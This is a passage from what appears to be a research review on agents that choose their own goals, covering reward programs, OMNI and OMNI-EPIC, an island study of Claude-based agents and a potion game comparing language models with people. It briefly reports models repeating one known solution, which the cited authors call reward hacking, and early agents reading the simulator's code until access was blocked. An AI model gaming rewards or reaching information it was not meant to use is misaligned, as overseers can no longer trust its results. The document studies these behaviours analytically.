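GLAM avoids the objection about human beliefs because its reward depends on whether the agent reached the ball in the simulator, not on what anyone thinks. If some internal state helps the model distinguish "in front" from "to the left", training preserves that state because it helps the agent reach the ball. This meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition more directly than training on people's ratings does. It should also partly answer Bender and Koller's objection, because a model that receives the results of "go forward" is in a similar position to one that is shown what a program does.

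However, this grounding is in a small simulated world that the agent knows only through text, and it does not extend to every word. In the test with invented names, the agent can reach a "faze dax" just by matching those two words in the goal to the same words in the description of the room. If it can do that almost as well as it can reach a ball, its success with "ball" is no evidence that it knows what a ball is. The failures with synonyms and French suggest that even the grounding of the commands was largely tied to particular strings of words, whereas a person who had learned to steer by the command "go forward" would also understand "move ahead".

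Neither experiment can settle whether the words had meaning before the model acted. Pretraining made learning much faster, so the model must have learned something from text that fitted the grid world, as both sides would expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that some of its states may already have referred to directions and objects, while Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful reflection of meaning from text. The model's poor performance before it trained in the grid world does not settle the question either, since someone can know what every word in a sailing manual means and still be unable to sail.

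MAGELLAN's competence predictor learned from the agent's own attempts to distinguish "grow lion" in a scene with water from the same words in a scene without it. Its representations therefore carry information about what this agent can do, which no text could have supplied. But the predictor would need to make the same distinction even if every noun were an arbitrary code. Replacing the words with codes, as Mu and colleagues did with game messages, would show how much the words' ordinary meanings contribute.

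A stronger test would need a model that perceives more than text. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, more interesting than language models attached to a separate controller. These robot models are trained on a combination of images, language, the position of the robot's body and its movements. Training can therefore preserve internal states because they help the robot produce a particular result in the physical world.

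## Goals written as programs

HERAKLES needed people to supply each goal and a separate test of whether the agent had reached it. A goal written as a program contains its own test, because running the program on a record of behaviour produces a score. The program's text is the representation z in the pair (z, R), and running it computes R. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed such programs as a model of the goals people invent for themselves. One of their examples is a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park, a goal that no target position or photograph could express.

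### Ninety-eight invented games

To collect such goals, the researchers asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, and then each invent a single-player game. Participants described in writing how to set up, play and score their game, and could play it and revise the description. The study produced 98 usable games and recordings of everything the participants did in the room.

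The games reflected physical common sense. People threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. One participant who wanted to throw a large beach ball specified that it should land on the bin because it would not fit inside.

The researchers then translated each description by hand into a small formal language they adapted from one used in planning software. Its predicates are statements such as "the player holds the ball" or "the ball is in the bin". It also has time operators, which require something to be true at one moment, throughout a period, or after something else. Every program has a section on how to play and a section on scoring, and it can also specify how to arrange the room and when the game ends.

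One participant's game was to throw a ball against a wall and then catch or touch it. In words, the program looks roughly like this:

- Play, for any ball and any wall:
  1. At some moment, the player holds the ball.
  2. For a period after that, the ball is moving and the player is not holding it. During this period, it touches the wall.
  3. At some moment after that, the player is holding or touching the ball.
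- Scoring: one point each time this sequence occurs.

An interpreter runs the program on a recording, tracking which step the player has reached. A throw that bounces back into the player's hands scores a point. If the ball hits the wall and rolls under the bed, the third step never happens and the throw scores nothing. The game also shows why a target state isn't enough to define some goals. A scoring throw ends with the ball in the player's hands, where it started, so the final state alone doesn't show that the player achieved anything.

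The preprint of *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) describes a check of the translations against the recordings of participants. The 98 programs have 249 parts, and behaviour in the recordings satisfies 226 of them. Eighty-six participants satisfied at least one part of their own game's program, and 56 satisfied all of it. This is only moderate evidence that the translations are right, since people can fail at their own games. The sample also favours goals that are easy to write as programs, because the instructions required a scoring system and the researchers excluded games that were unclear or depended too much on subjective judgement.

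### How the generator invents new games

Davidson and colleagues also built a program that invents games in this language. It has to search a space made up mostly of nonsense, such as a game that begins by putting the desk in a chair, so it needs a measure of how much a program resembles something a person would propose. This measure, called fitness, is a weighted sum of 89 features:

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

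Here φ(g) is the list of features of game g and θ is the list of learned weights. Some features are simple checks, such as whether the scoring rules mention every part of the game. Others measure how closely the program's wording resembles that of people's programs. Two features approximate common sense by checking how many of the program's conditions, such as a ball being in a bin, someone has satisfied in the recordings.

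To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 corrupted copies of each human game by deleting a random part and growing a random replacement. Training then minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)} + \sum_k e^{f(g_k^-)}}$$

where g⁺ is a real game and the g⁻ are corrupted ones. With a single corrupted copy, the loss is 0.69 if both games have the same fitness, and 0.13 if the real one is ahead by 2.

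The search keeps an archive with 2,000 places, each for a different mixture of activities, such as one kind of throwing plus one kind of stacking. It starts from random programs. At each step it picks a game from the archive and changes it, for example by swapping a part with another game. The new version enters the archive if the place for its mixture is empty or if it is fitter than the game already there. The 98 human games would occupy only 47 of the 2,000 places, so most places are for mixtures that no participant proposed.

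### How people rated the games

A second group of 100 people rated 30 human games, 30 generated games from the same places in the archive, and 30 generated games from places with no human example. They did not know which was which. These are the average ratings out of 5, as reported in the preprint:

| Measure | Human games | Generated, familiar mixture | Generated, new mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
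| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Generated games with familiar mixtures did not differ significantly from human games on any of the study's seven measures. They were not simply copies of the human games. When a generated game was paired with a human one, on average only about a third of the recorded behaviour that satisfied part of at least one of the two games satisfied part of both.

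Davidson and colleagues call these games indistinguishable from human ones. That is a little strong, because nobody asked the raters to guess which games came from people, and the raters often disagreed with one another. GPT-4 had also rewritten all the programs, including the human ones, as English descriptions. This made the comparison fair, but it may have made the human games, which averaged only 2.81 for how human they seemed, seem less human.

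The generator did clearly worse with new mixtures, even after the researchers dropped the ten least fit of these games from the analysis. The parts of these games usually make sense separately but not together. In one game, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks, but loses four points for each golf ball that lands in the bin. Higher fitness predicted that people would find a game more fun and human-like but less creative, as one would expect from a measure that rewards resemblance to 98 examples.

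The generator models how people come up with goals, and no agent learned to play the games it produces. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding learning progress or curiosity to the fitness measure, which would make the generator more useful to an autotelic agent.

### Asking a language model which tasks are interesting

An agent that can write its own goals as programs will never run out of them, and choosing them by learning progress will not stop it from wasting time. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is learnable, so the agent makes progress forever without learning anything worthwhile.

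They solve this by asking a language model which tasks are interesting. They argue that every formula for interestingness so far has gone wrong once an agent optimised it, while people can recognise interesting things without a formula. People also write about what interests and bores them, so they expect a model trained on that text to "already internalize human concepts of interestingness".

In the first version of OMNI, the tasks come from a fixed list, and the system weights each one by learning progress. It then gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others are interesting. The system multiplies the weights of the boring ones by 0.001. For example, if "collect seven pieces of wood" has a weight of 0.3 and "make a stone pickaxe" has 0.1, the agent would spend 75% of its time on the wood with learning progress alone. If the model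 labels the wood task boring, the agent spends 99.7% of its time on the pickaxe.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that only changed a number, and 1,023 that always ended in failure. The table shows how many tasks the agent could do at least 20% of the time after training:

| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks (of 105) |
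|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and the language model | 14 | 82 |

The agent with the language model also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it hardly practised them, presumably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood can also collect seven. It did about as well as an agent whose filter was always right.

However, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and their prompt included examples of how to choose. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 could recognise repetition, including when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of the interesting ones. This is a much narrower ability than judging what is worth doing as people would, and testing for that would require comparing the model's choices with people's. Zhang and colleagues also expect the model's judgements to become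 less reliable if a system optimises against them, and suggest correcting them with human feedback.

In the second version, set in a realistic simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposes tasks and writes a test for each one in code. "Pick up an apple, then put it down" becomes a list of two states, one in which the apple's "picked up" property is true and a later one in which it is false. The agent learned 13 tasks to a success rate of at least 60%, compared with 2 for an agent that used learning progress on randomly generated tasks. Most of the random tasks were too hard because they could require up to ten states in a row, so the comparison provides little evidence about interestingness.

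### Writing the environment as well

OMNI still needs someone to build the kitchen. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had the language model write the environment too. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads descriptions of some similar tasks that the agent has learned or failed, and proposes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments.
2. It writes Python code for a physics simulator. The code builds the bridge, moves the segments, calculates the reward and decides when an attempt ends. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and has up to five tries to fix it.
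3. A second prompt compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different.
4. A simulated wheeled robot trains on the task, starting from the policy it learned for the most similar earlier task.
5. A separate piece of code, also written by the model, checks whether the robot succeeded. If it did not, the model can revise the task, for example by removing obstacles.

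In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. Once it had learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. It failed to push a box on a moving platform, and later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

OMNI-EPIC produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or without the requests for interesting tasks. It also scored higher on a measure that counts tasks that are new, learnable and interesting. But that measure uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, so OMNI-EPIC has an advantage over versions without those requests.

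The robot has a separate policy for each task, so no policy takes the program as input. *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one goal-conditioned agent on all its goals. A language model writes each goal as code for a reward function, using estimates of how difficult and learnable the goal is. The agent then chooses among these goals by learning progress. In preliminary experiments, a higher proportion of the goals were learnable than with a version of OMNI-EPIC adapted to the same kind of agent.

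A more recent system, *CODE-SHARP* (2026), builds reward programs out of other reward programs, so that a program for making an iron pickaxe can call programs for its prerequisites. In a version of Crafter, the agent made iron pickaxes and iron swords in over 94% of attempts and mined diamonds in 16%. An agent trained with OMNI got only as far as stone tools, which the paper attributes to OMNI's fixed sequences of target states. CODE-SHARP can switch to a different program at each step, which helps if the agent runs out of wood halfway through. The language model could not read the game's official achievements, but in the main experiments it could read the rest of the source code, so it did not have to discover how the game works.

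*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) points out that OMNI-EPIC works only where people can program the environment, and guides the agents' training with a model that looks at what they do.

### What code adds

A program gives the same score every time it runs on the same recording. Unlike the similarity scores that Huang and colleagues tested, it also responds exactly to an added "not" or a change in the order of the steps.

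Programs can also be recombined more freely than IMAGINE's sentences. Five patterns account for about half of the conditions in the 98 human games, but half of the 126 patterns appear only once. Davidson and colleagues' generator did much worse when it could no longer swap parts between games. Recombining sensible parts can still produce a goal that isn't sensible, as in the golf-ball game.

Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the habit of turning every goal directly into a reward function. A program also produces a number, but its parts can still be used in other ways. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (2025), Davidson, Todd and other researchers used such programs to work out what a player was trying to do. People invented 394 goals for a game in which each attempt is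 a single ball launch, so there are only 36,000 combinations of power and angle. The researchers scored every possible shot under each goal's program and calculated which goal made a player's actual shots most likely. The players had also scored their own attempts, which provided a better check on the translations into programs than the bedroom study had.

People can read a program before any agent trains on it. The golf-ball penalty is obvious from the scoring rule. By contrast, Luo and colleagues had to analyse scores and run robot trials to show that Robometer rewarded opening the wrong drawer.

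Language models can also write effective reward programs. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), rewards written by a system called Eureka outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka revises its programs using a summary of how training went, but people give it the tasks.

### What the code actually checks

Reading a program helps only if its predicates mean what their names suggest. In the bedroom, "the ball is in the bin" works because the simulator records every object exactly and the researchers wrote code that tests this record. As in DECSTR, the designers supplied the predicates, and a real robot would have to work out from its cameras whether each one holds. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) has a language model write programs for goals such as potting a ball in billiards without touching a cushion. These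 programs check for higher-level patterns, but still in the record of a simulation.

The names make no difference to the score, but they matter a great deal to a language model that writes code to match a description, and the description and the code can come apart. An example that Zhang and colleagues give of GPT-4's output includes these tasks:

- "Recognize and locate the coffee machine" has the single condition that the coffee machine is visible. An agent that happens to face the machine succeeds, whether or not it can tell it from a toaster.
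- "Slice the potato with the knife" requires the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, and then the potato to be sliced. The code does not check what sliced it.

The second omission may be harmless in this kitchen if a knife is the only way to slice anything. The code would then be correct because of how the simulator works, and it could fail elsewhere. One of the randomly generated tasks has the opposite problem. The code requires a knife in a pot, but GPT-4's description says to put a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. The agent receives its goal from the description and its reward from the code, so it would be punished for doing what it was told.

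Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether OMNI-EPIC's robot had completed its tasks. The people agreed with the coded check 72.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from vague descriptions or mistaken viewers, but it is too common to ignore. The robot does not train on this check, so the check is harder to exploit than the reward. But if the check wrongly passes a failed attempt, the task enters the archive as a success, and the system may base harder tasks on a skill the robot doesn't have.

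Exact scoring therefore guarantees only that the agent is judged consistently. Checking that the code scores the right thing requires comparing it with the intended goal, and OMNI-EPIC leaves that comparison to the model that wrote both.

Some goals may not have a suitable program. Davidson and colleagues give the example "I want to do well in school". Different people would score this goal differently, and its meaning may change as a child grows up. They suggest representing such a goal as a distribution over many programs. An agent could then be uncertain about what its goal requires, which none of the systems described here allows.

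## Language-model agents left to choose their own goals

OMNI uses a language model to propose or select tasks, so its agent always has a task. In *Is this machine playing?*, researchers at MIT gave language-model agents a body and a world without setting them a task or asking them to invent one. The agents set themselves goals, and afterwards they were generally better than newcomers at goals the researchers chose.

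### A body, some notes and no task

Each agent, called Eko, is an ordinary coding assistant, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It controls a body on a simulated island with platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It can move to a position, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. Eko observes the island through a list of everything on it, with each thing's name, position, size, orientation, shape and colour, and never receives an image. The highest platform is named "Spire". The instructions leave out the fact that the rock produces new cubes when it hits something with enough force.

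A program starts each session with the word "Begin" and, whenever Eko stops, prompts it to continue doing whatever it wants. After an hour, the program wipes the conversation and resets the island to its original state, but Eko keeps its files, including a log of past events and a file of knowledge and techniques. Thirteen agents ran for 30 hours each from the same starting point. The language model's weights never changed, so an agent could carry something from one hour to the next only by writing it down.

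The researchers added the hourly resets because agents that ran for more than a few hours became less active and often got stuck doing nothing. Over the 30 hours, the agents therefore had 30 fresh starts and regular encouragement, which is easier to sustain than directing themselves for 30 hours without help.

### What the agents set out to do

One agent tried to climb the Spire in its first hour and fell short. In the next hour it found it could use the rock as a step, and it got to the top. Later it wrote its name in cubes, mounted the ring on a platform as a basketball hoop, and bowled the rock at ten cubes. After it threw the ring into the sea by mistake, it built a heart as a memorial to the ring.

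Another agent drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions. Each time, it checked a list of its earlier figures and chose one not on it, such as an anchor, a butterfly or an hourglass. A third set out to put a cube on each of the eleven platforms within one session and called this the "Grand Slam". A fourth surrounded a monument with eight cubes and hopped from cube to cube around it, under a rule it had stated in advance that it must not touch the ground.

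The hopping goal, like many of the games that people invented in the simulated bedroom, depends on the agent's whole behaviour and not on where it ends up. Eko supplies both parts of such a goal, the sentence that describes it and the judgement of whether Eko's behaviour fits that description.

One agent corrected a judgement of this kind. It was juggling two cubes by throwing them and catching them with the pick-up command, and its program recorded 50 out of 50 rounds as successful in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so the agent concluded that it had mostly been grabbing the cubes just after letting go of them. It withdrew the record, along with an earlier record of ten rounds for which it had already built a monument. It then added a wait between rounds, lengthened it after finding it too short, and managed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds. The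 agent kept the same goal description but replaced a faulty goal-achievement function with a better one. LMA3 had no way to correct its judge like this.

### How much came from the instructions

The agents had a character file called SOUL.md, which included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." and described them as loving exploration and hating to act blindly. An agent with these instructions could be expected to look for things to do, so the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

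This is good evidence that the file did not cause the variety. However, the agents in those five runs still had other encouragement from the memory files, which included a template for recording each hypothesis and what would confirm or refute it. That template may partly explain the agents' habit of running small experiments.

The choice of assistant made more difference. The researchers gave the full instructions to five agents running GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and five running Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten agents recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time editing files or resting than the Claude agents did. Because the model and the assistant software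 changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Thirty hours of experience compared with none

To test whether the agents had learned anything, the researchers gave them four goals and an hour for each on a fresh copy of the island. They compared the 13 experienced agents with 13 identical ones whose memory files were still empty.

| Result | After 30 hours | No experience |
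|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Most five-block towers built by one agent | 16 | 6 |
| Average number of objects put on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Tallest single tower | Similar | Similar |

The groups are small. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The results for the Spire are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

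Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so building a third requires knowing how to make cubes with the rock. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered this. A newcomer could discover it too. One built two towers, said that this was the maximum, and used its remaining time to try other things. When it threw the rock, a new cube appeared, and it went on to finish five towers.

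The experiment shows that self-directed time was useful, but not that it was more useful than assigned work, because the researchers did not include a comparison with agents that had spent 30 hours on assigned tasks. They had also put the trick with the rock into the world for agents to find, so the tower goal rewarded a discovery the researchers had planned.

### Erasing one technique from memory

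The researchers then tested whether particular skills depended on particular notes. They deleted every mention of one technique from an experienced agent's memory files, then ran the agent with the edited and unedited files five times on each of the four goals.

- Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, one agent built two towers on average instead of six. Its scores on the other three goals did not change.
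- Another agent had noted how to throw a block higher by jumping first. Without this note, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. It put more objects on the Spire than before, perhaps because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.
- A third agent had written that placing cubes could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and its towers became significantly taller once the researchers deleted it.

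The researchers chose these three agents because of what their notes contained, and each set of five runs repeats a test of one agent's memory. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often notes matter. But they show that the skill depended on the text in these cases, which is much harder to establish for a neural network whose weights have changed.

A false note can also persist because it discourages the agent from testing it. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping lifts the body by only about two centimetres, and told its future self not to waste time trying to climb. Other agents regularly jumped onto platforms, but this one never stood on one, either in its 30 hours or in the tests, so it never saw the evidence that would have corrected the note. The memory template includes instructions to mark uncertain claims and rewrite disproved ones, but these could not help with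 an error the agent had stopped testing. The same agent drew 25 figures on the ground, so this one wrong note may have shaped its whole choice of goals.

### A throw the designers did not know about

Throwing during a jump surprised the researchers too. A block thrown from the ground at full speed cannot reach the Spire, but six of the 13 agents discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it while rising in a jump.

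One agent found this out by following up a failed prediction. A block thrown from standing had reached a height of 19.55, and the agent expected a block thrown during a jump to reach about 26, but it reached 32.24. The agent suggested that the block inherits some of the body's speed, and realized it could test this by throwing on the way down. If the extra height came only from releasing the block higher up, this throw would also beat the throw from standing. If the block inherits the body's speed, the downward motion should weaken the throw. The block reached only 16.27, lower than the throw from standing, which supports the agent's explanation.

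The simulator's code confirms the explanation. It sets the speed and direction of a thrown object to

$$v_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat{d} + 6\,\hat{y} + 0.35\,v_{\text{body}}$$

Here s is the speed the agent requests, up to 10 metres per second, d̂ is the throw direction, ŷ points straight up, and v_body is the agent's body velocity. A full-strength upward throw from standing therefore starts at 16 metres per second. If the body is rising at 10 metres per second, the throw starts at 19.5, and if it is falling at 10, the throw starts at 12.5. Height above the release point grows with the square of the starting speed, so the throw made while rising goes about 49% higher than the standing throw, and the throw made while falling reaches about 39% less height.

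The designers did not know about this term because they had not asked for it. OpenAI's Codex added it while writing the island's code from their description. The agents could not have read that code, since the researchers had blocked access to it after agents in early runs read it. The discovery was therefore real, but the idea behind it was familiar. Objects thrown from a moving body also inherit its motion in the real world, and this is described in the text that any large language model is trained on. The agents still had to find out whether it held on this island and how to use it.

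The agents' explanations were not always so good. One agent concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage, but the island has no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared measurements that were not comparable.

### Invention or replay?

One objection is that Eko invents nothing. People already do and write about bowling, basketball, constellations and memorials, so a language model placed on an island may simply continue the story in the most likely way. The researchers reply that replaying memorised examples cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the island was new to the agents and what they learned there made them better at later tasks.

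That reply is convincing for the agents' skills but less convincing for their goals. An agent could not have learned how to climb this particular Spire from text, but it could have learned from a great deal of text that a spire is worth climbing. The names in the observations add to the problem, because words like "Spire", "Peak" and "Ring" already carry some human hints about what to do with these objects. Running the agents with names like "object 7" and "object 12" instead would help show how much the names matter.

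Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give a small example of how a suggestive object can affect behaviour. They told a language model to walk through simple mazes to a goal square. Some mazes contained a useless key, with no door for it to open. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Someone who saw only its movements might have taken the key for one of its goals. Arghal and colleagues could rule this out because they had assigned the goal themselves. They recommend examining a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. In the island study, nobody had assigned a goal and the researchers did not examine the model's internal states, but they did have the agents' written statements of what they were about to attempt, which are better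 evidence than movements alone.

The goals chosen in an earlier experiment look much more like replay of training data. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let a small language model, Qwen3-4B, list, read and write files in a folder and keep a file of long-term memories. Unlike Eko, it had explicit instructions to be curious and to propose a task for itself before each run. Left alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs to detect square numbers and perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these exercises are common in such models' training data.

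The agent explored its folder only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often reread the same files repeatedly. It also proposed a completed task again whenever it had failed to record that the task was done. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. When a user asked for something more novel, it complied in the next run, but it did not write the request down and so lost it. These are informal observations without scores, and the model is far smaller than Claude Opus 4.7. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference from Eko is due to the model and how much to the surroundings.

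Still, in both experiments the model seems to have done what people typically do in that setting. In a folder of code, the agent wrote the programs that beginners write. On an island with cubes and a ring, the agents built towers and played basketball. The kinds of goal came mostly from human writing, while the particular goals, such as hopping round eight cubes without touching the ground, depended on what each agent had already built and learned. These agents went further than IMAGINE, which made new goals by exchanging one word for another, but no agent is known to have come up with a kind of activity that people have no name for.

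### Claude as the judge of Claude

The island runs produced too much text for people to read in full, so the researchers used Claude models to analyse it. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the recordings into activities, using a list the researchers had drawn up after watching replays. Claude Opus 5 rated how playfully three Claude models behaved. A language model also catalogued 682 episodes of play in 23 runs, an average of about 38 for each Claude Opus 4.7 agent, 22 for each Kimi agent and 15 for each GPT-5.5 agent.

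The judge could count an episode only if the agent had done something on the island, not just talked about play. For the catalogue, the judge had to quote its evidence and could report that it found no episodes. The researchers hid the models' identities from the judge when it compared them.

Even with these measures, the judge may still rate behaviour like its own more highly, and the paper describes no comparison with human ratings. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on each sign of play, but the score adds up the ratings of all episodes, so an agent can score higher just by doing more.

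The claim that the agents play and the comparisons between models depend on the judge. The finding that experience helped is based on counts of towers and objects and on the time of a throw, so the judge does not affect it.

### Six potions to choose from

The island study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would have chosen similar goals. Molinaro and colleagues made that comparison with a much simpler potion game. A player picks one of six potions as a goal, then chooses two or four ingredients in order. The flask fills only if the recipe is right. With four ingredients available, there are 4 × 3 = 12 recipes for a two-ingredient potion and 24 for a four-ingredient one. Some potions use other potions as ingredients, and some recipes share a hidden structure, so solving one can help with another.

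The game has three stages:

1. In 12 practice rounds, the game assigns the goals.
2. In the next 144 rounds, players choose their own goals.
3. In a surprise test of 32 rounds, players have to make each of the six potions four times, along with two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. They get no feedback.

The 175 people did not know a test was coming and earned nothing extra for learning recipes. The language models played a text version in which each prompt contained the history of the game so far. Each of the five models played 50 times. Four were general models, and the fifth, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments to predict what people do.

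To measure how widely players spread their choices, Molinaro and colleagues used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of free rounds in which a player chose potion i. A player who chooses all six equally often scores 1.79, and one who always chooses the same potion scores 0. Choosing one potion 97.5% of the time and a second one otherwise gives about 0.12. These are the average results:

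| Player | Right recipe in free rounds | Right recipe in the test, six familiar potions | Same goal as in the previous round | Entropy of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

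GPT-5's median entropy was zero, so in at least half of its games it chose the same potion in all 144 free rounds. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player scores by knowing one recipe out of six and getting the rest wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive, but unlike GPT-5, it usually failed to make the potion it chose most often, which was the first on the list in every game. Centaur changed goals more often than people did, and its results were poor throughout.

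Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as reward hacking, meaning that the models kept using a solution they already knew to get positive feedback. This seems a little harsh, since the prompt described a game in which players create potions, and the models did that by creating one every time. But people weren't told to learn all the recipes either, and most of them learned several.

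The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rehearsed its recipes in turn, as people did, and had a similar preference for easy potions. But it scored almost perfectly on the test at the end of nearly every game, whereas people's results varied widely. People also often searched for a recipe by trying the ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen. They did this about 13 times per game on average, while no model, including Gemini, averaged more than four.

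On the two new potions, people chose the right recipe 15% of the time, and the models between 4% and 10%. The models could seldom extend what they had learned to recipes they had not practised.

### Reasoning, role-play and a newer model

GPT-5 ran with its lowest reasoning setting, so it might have chosen better with more reasoning. When Molinaro and colleagues asked three models to reason step by step before each choice, GPT-5's test score rose from 22% to 32%, but it repeated its previous goal even more often, in 98% of rounds. Qwen3 changed more than the paper's summary of small effects suggests. Its test score doubled to 38%, and its entropy rose from 0.20 to 0.73, still less than half the human figure. Gemini scored 100% in the test and became less repetitive than people.

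In another version, the prompt described the models as university students taking part in a psychology study for course credit. GPT-5 and Qwen3 barely changed their behavior. Gemini became less like people in one respect, cycling through the whole set of goals about ten times per game, compared with twice for people.

The researchers also changed the story, first turning potions into acrobatic moves and then, in a further version, replacing the important words with invented ones such as "dax" and "blicket". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better with acrobatics, but GPT-5 kept repeating one goal in both versions, so its repetition evidently did not depend on what the goals meant.

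The newest model they tested was GPT-5.4, which can operate a web page and so played the same visual version as people. It chose its previous goal again in 84% of rounds and scored 18% in the test. GPT-5 had repeated potions it could make, while GPT-5.4 tended to repeat goals and recipes whether or not they worked. The change from text to a web page may have contributed to its low scores, so this is weak evidence about whether newer models are getting worse at the task. But it does show that a model still differed from people when both played the same version.

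A second game tested whether players give up on a goal at the right time. Players filled a net with one kind of sea animal and lost everything in it if they switched to another kind, although switching was sometimes the better choice. People held on to their goals for too long. GPT-5 held on even longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never switched. Gemini and Qwen3 persisted about as long as people, but Qwen3 filled fewer nets, possibly because it picked the best replacement in 90% of its switches, compared with 95% for people. The human data for this game were public, so Gemini may have seen them in training.

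### Learning progress in people

The human data for the potion game came from a 2024 study by Molinaro et al., who concluded that latent learning progress drives people's choice of their own goals. Progress can be latent in this game because a player learns something by ruling out one of the twelve possible recipes, even though the flask is still empty. In 2021, Ten et al. had already reported that people monitor their learning progress when they explore out of curiosity.

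These findings give some psychological support to the rule that many autotelic agents use to choose goals. They also make GPT-5's behaviour look odder. Once it had solved a potion, its learning progress on that potion was zero, so an agent with a rule like MAGELLAN's would have moved on to another. People also rehearse recipes they already know, which fits the rule less well unless they do it because they have started to forget.

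### Why the two studies are compatible

The island agents kept finding new things to do, while most of the models in the potion game settled on one goal. Model strength may explain part of the difference, since Claude Opus 4.7 is stronger than the models in the potion game, but it can't explain all of it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both. In the potion game, Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly picked the first potion on the list, but on the island it showed all four signs of play the researchers looked for: making up rules, repeating activities with variations, make-believe, and changing its own goals.

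The settings differ in ways that probably matter. In the potion game, the agent repeatedly picks a number from 0 to 5, and the options never change. On the island, each thing an agent builds or finds gives it something else to try, and the agents write plans and keep notes about what they have already done. The potion prompt also included a history of earlier choices, but a list of 100 attempts at the same potion may encourage a language model to continue the pattern. The island agents started each hour with a record of varied activities, which may have encouraged more variety for the same reason. Neither study tested this.

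The studies also differ in what they test. The island study tests whether agents without a task produce varied goals and learn from pursuing them, while Molinaro and colleagues test whether models choose goals as people do. An agent could easily do the first without the second. For example, an agent that draws 25 pictures in 25 hours has goals and some variety, but nobody knows whether a person in its place would have chosen to draw the same things. The potion game therefore gives little support to OMNI's assumption that language models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting, and the island study did not test that assumption.

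## Self-chosen goals and human purposes

Neither the island nor the potion game tested whether the goals an agent chooses are useful to people. According to Sigaud and colleagues, an agent that decided what to do entirely by itself, without regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps even dangerous. They don't want people to go back to assigning every task. An agent can pick its own goals while people influence how it represents those goals or which ones it tends to pick.

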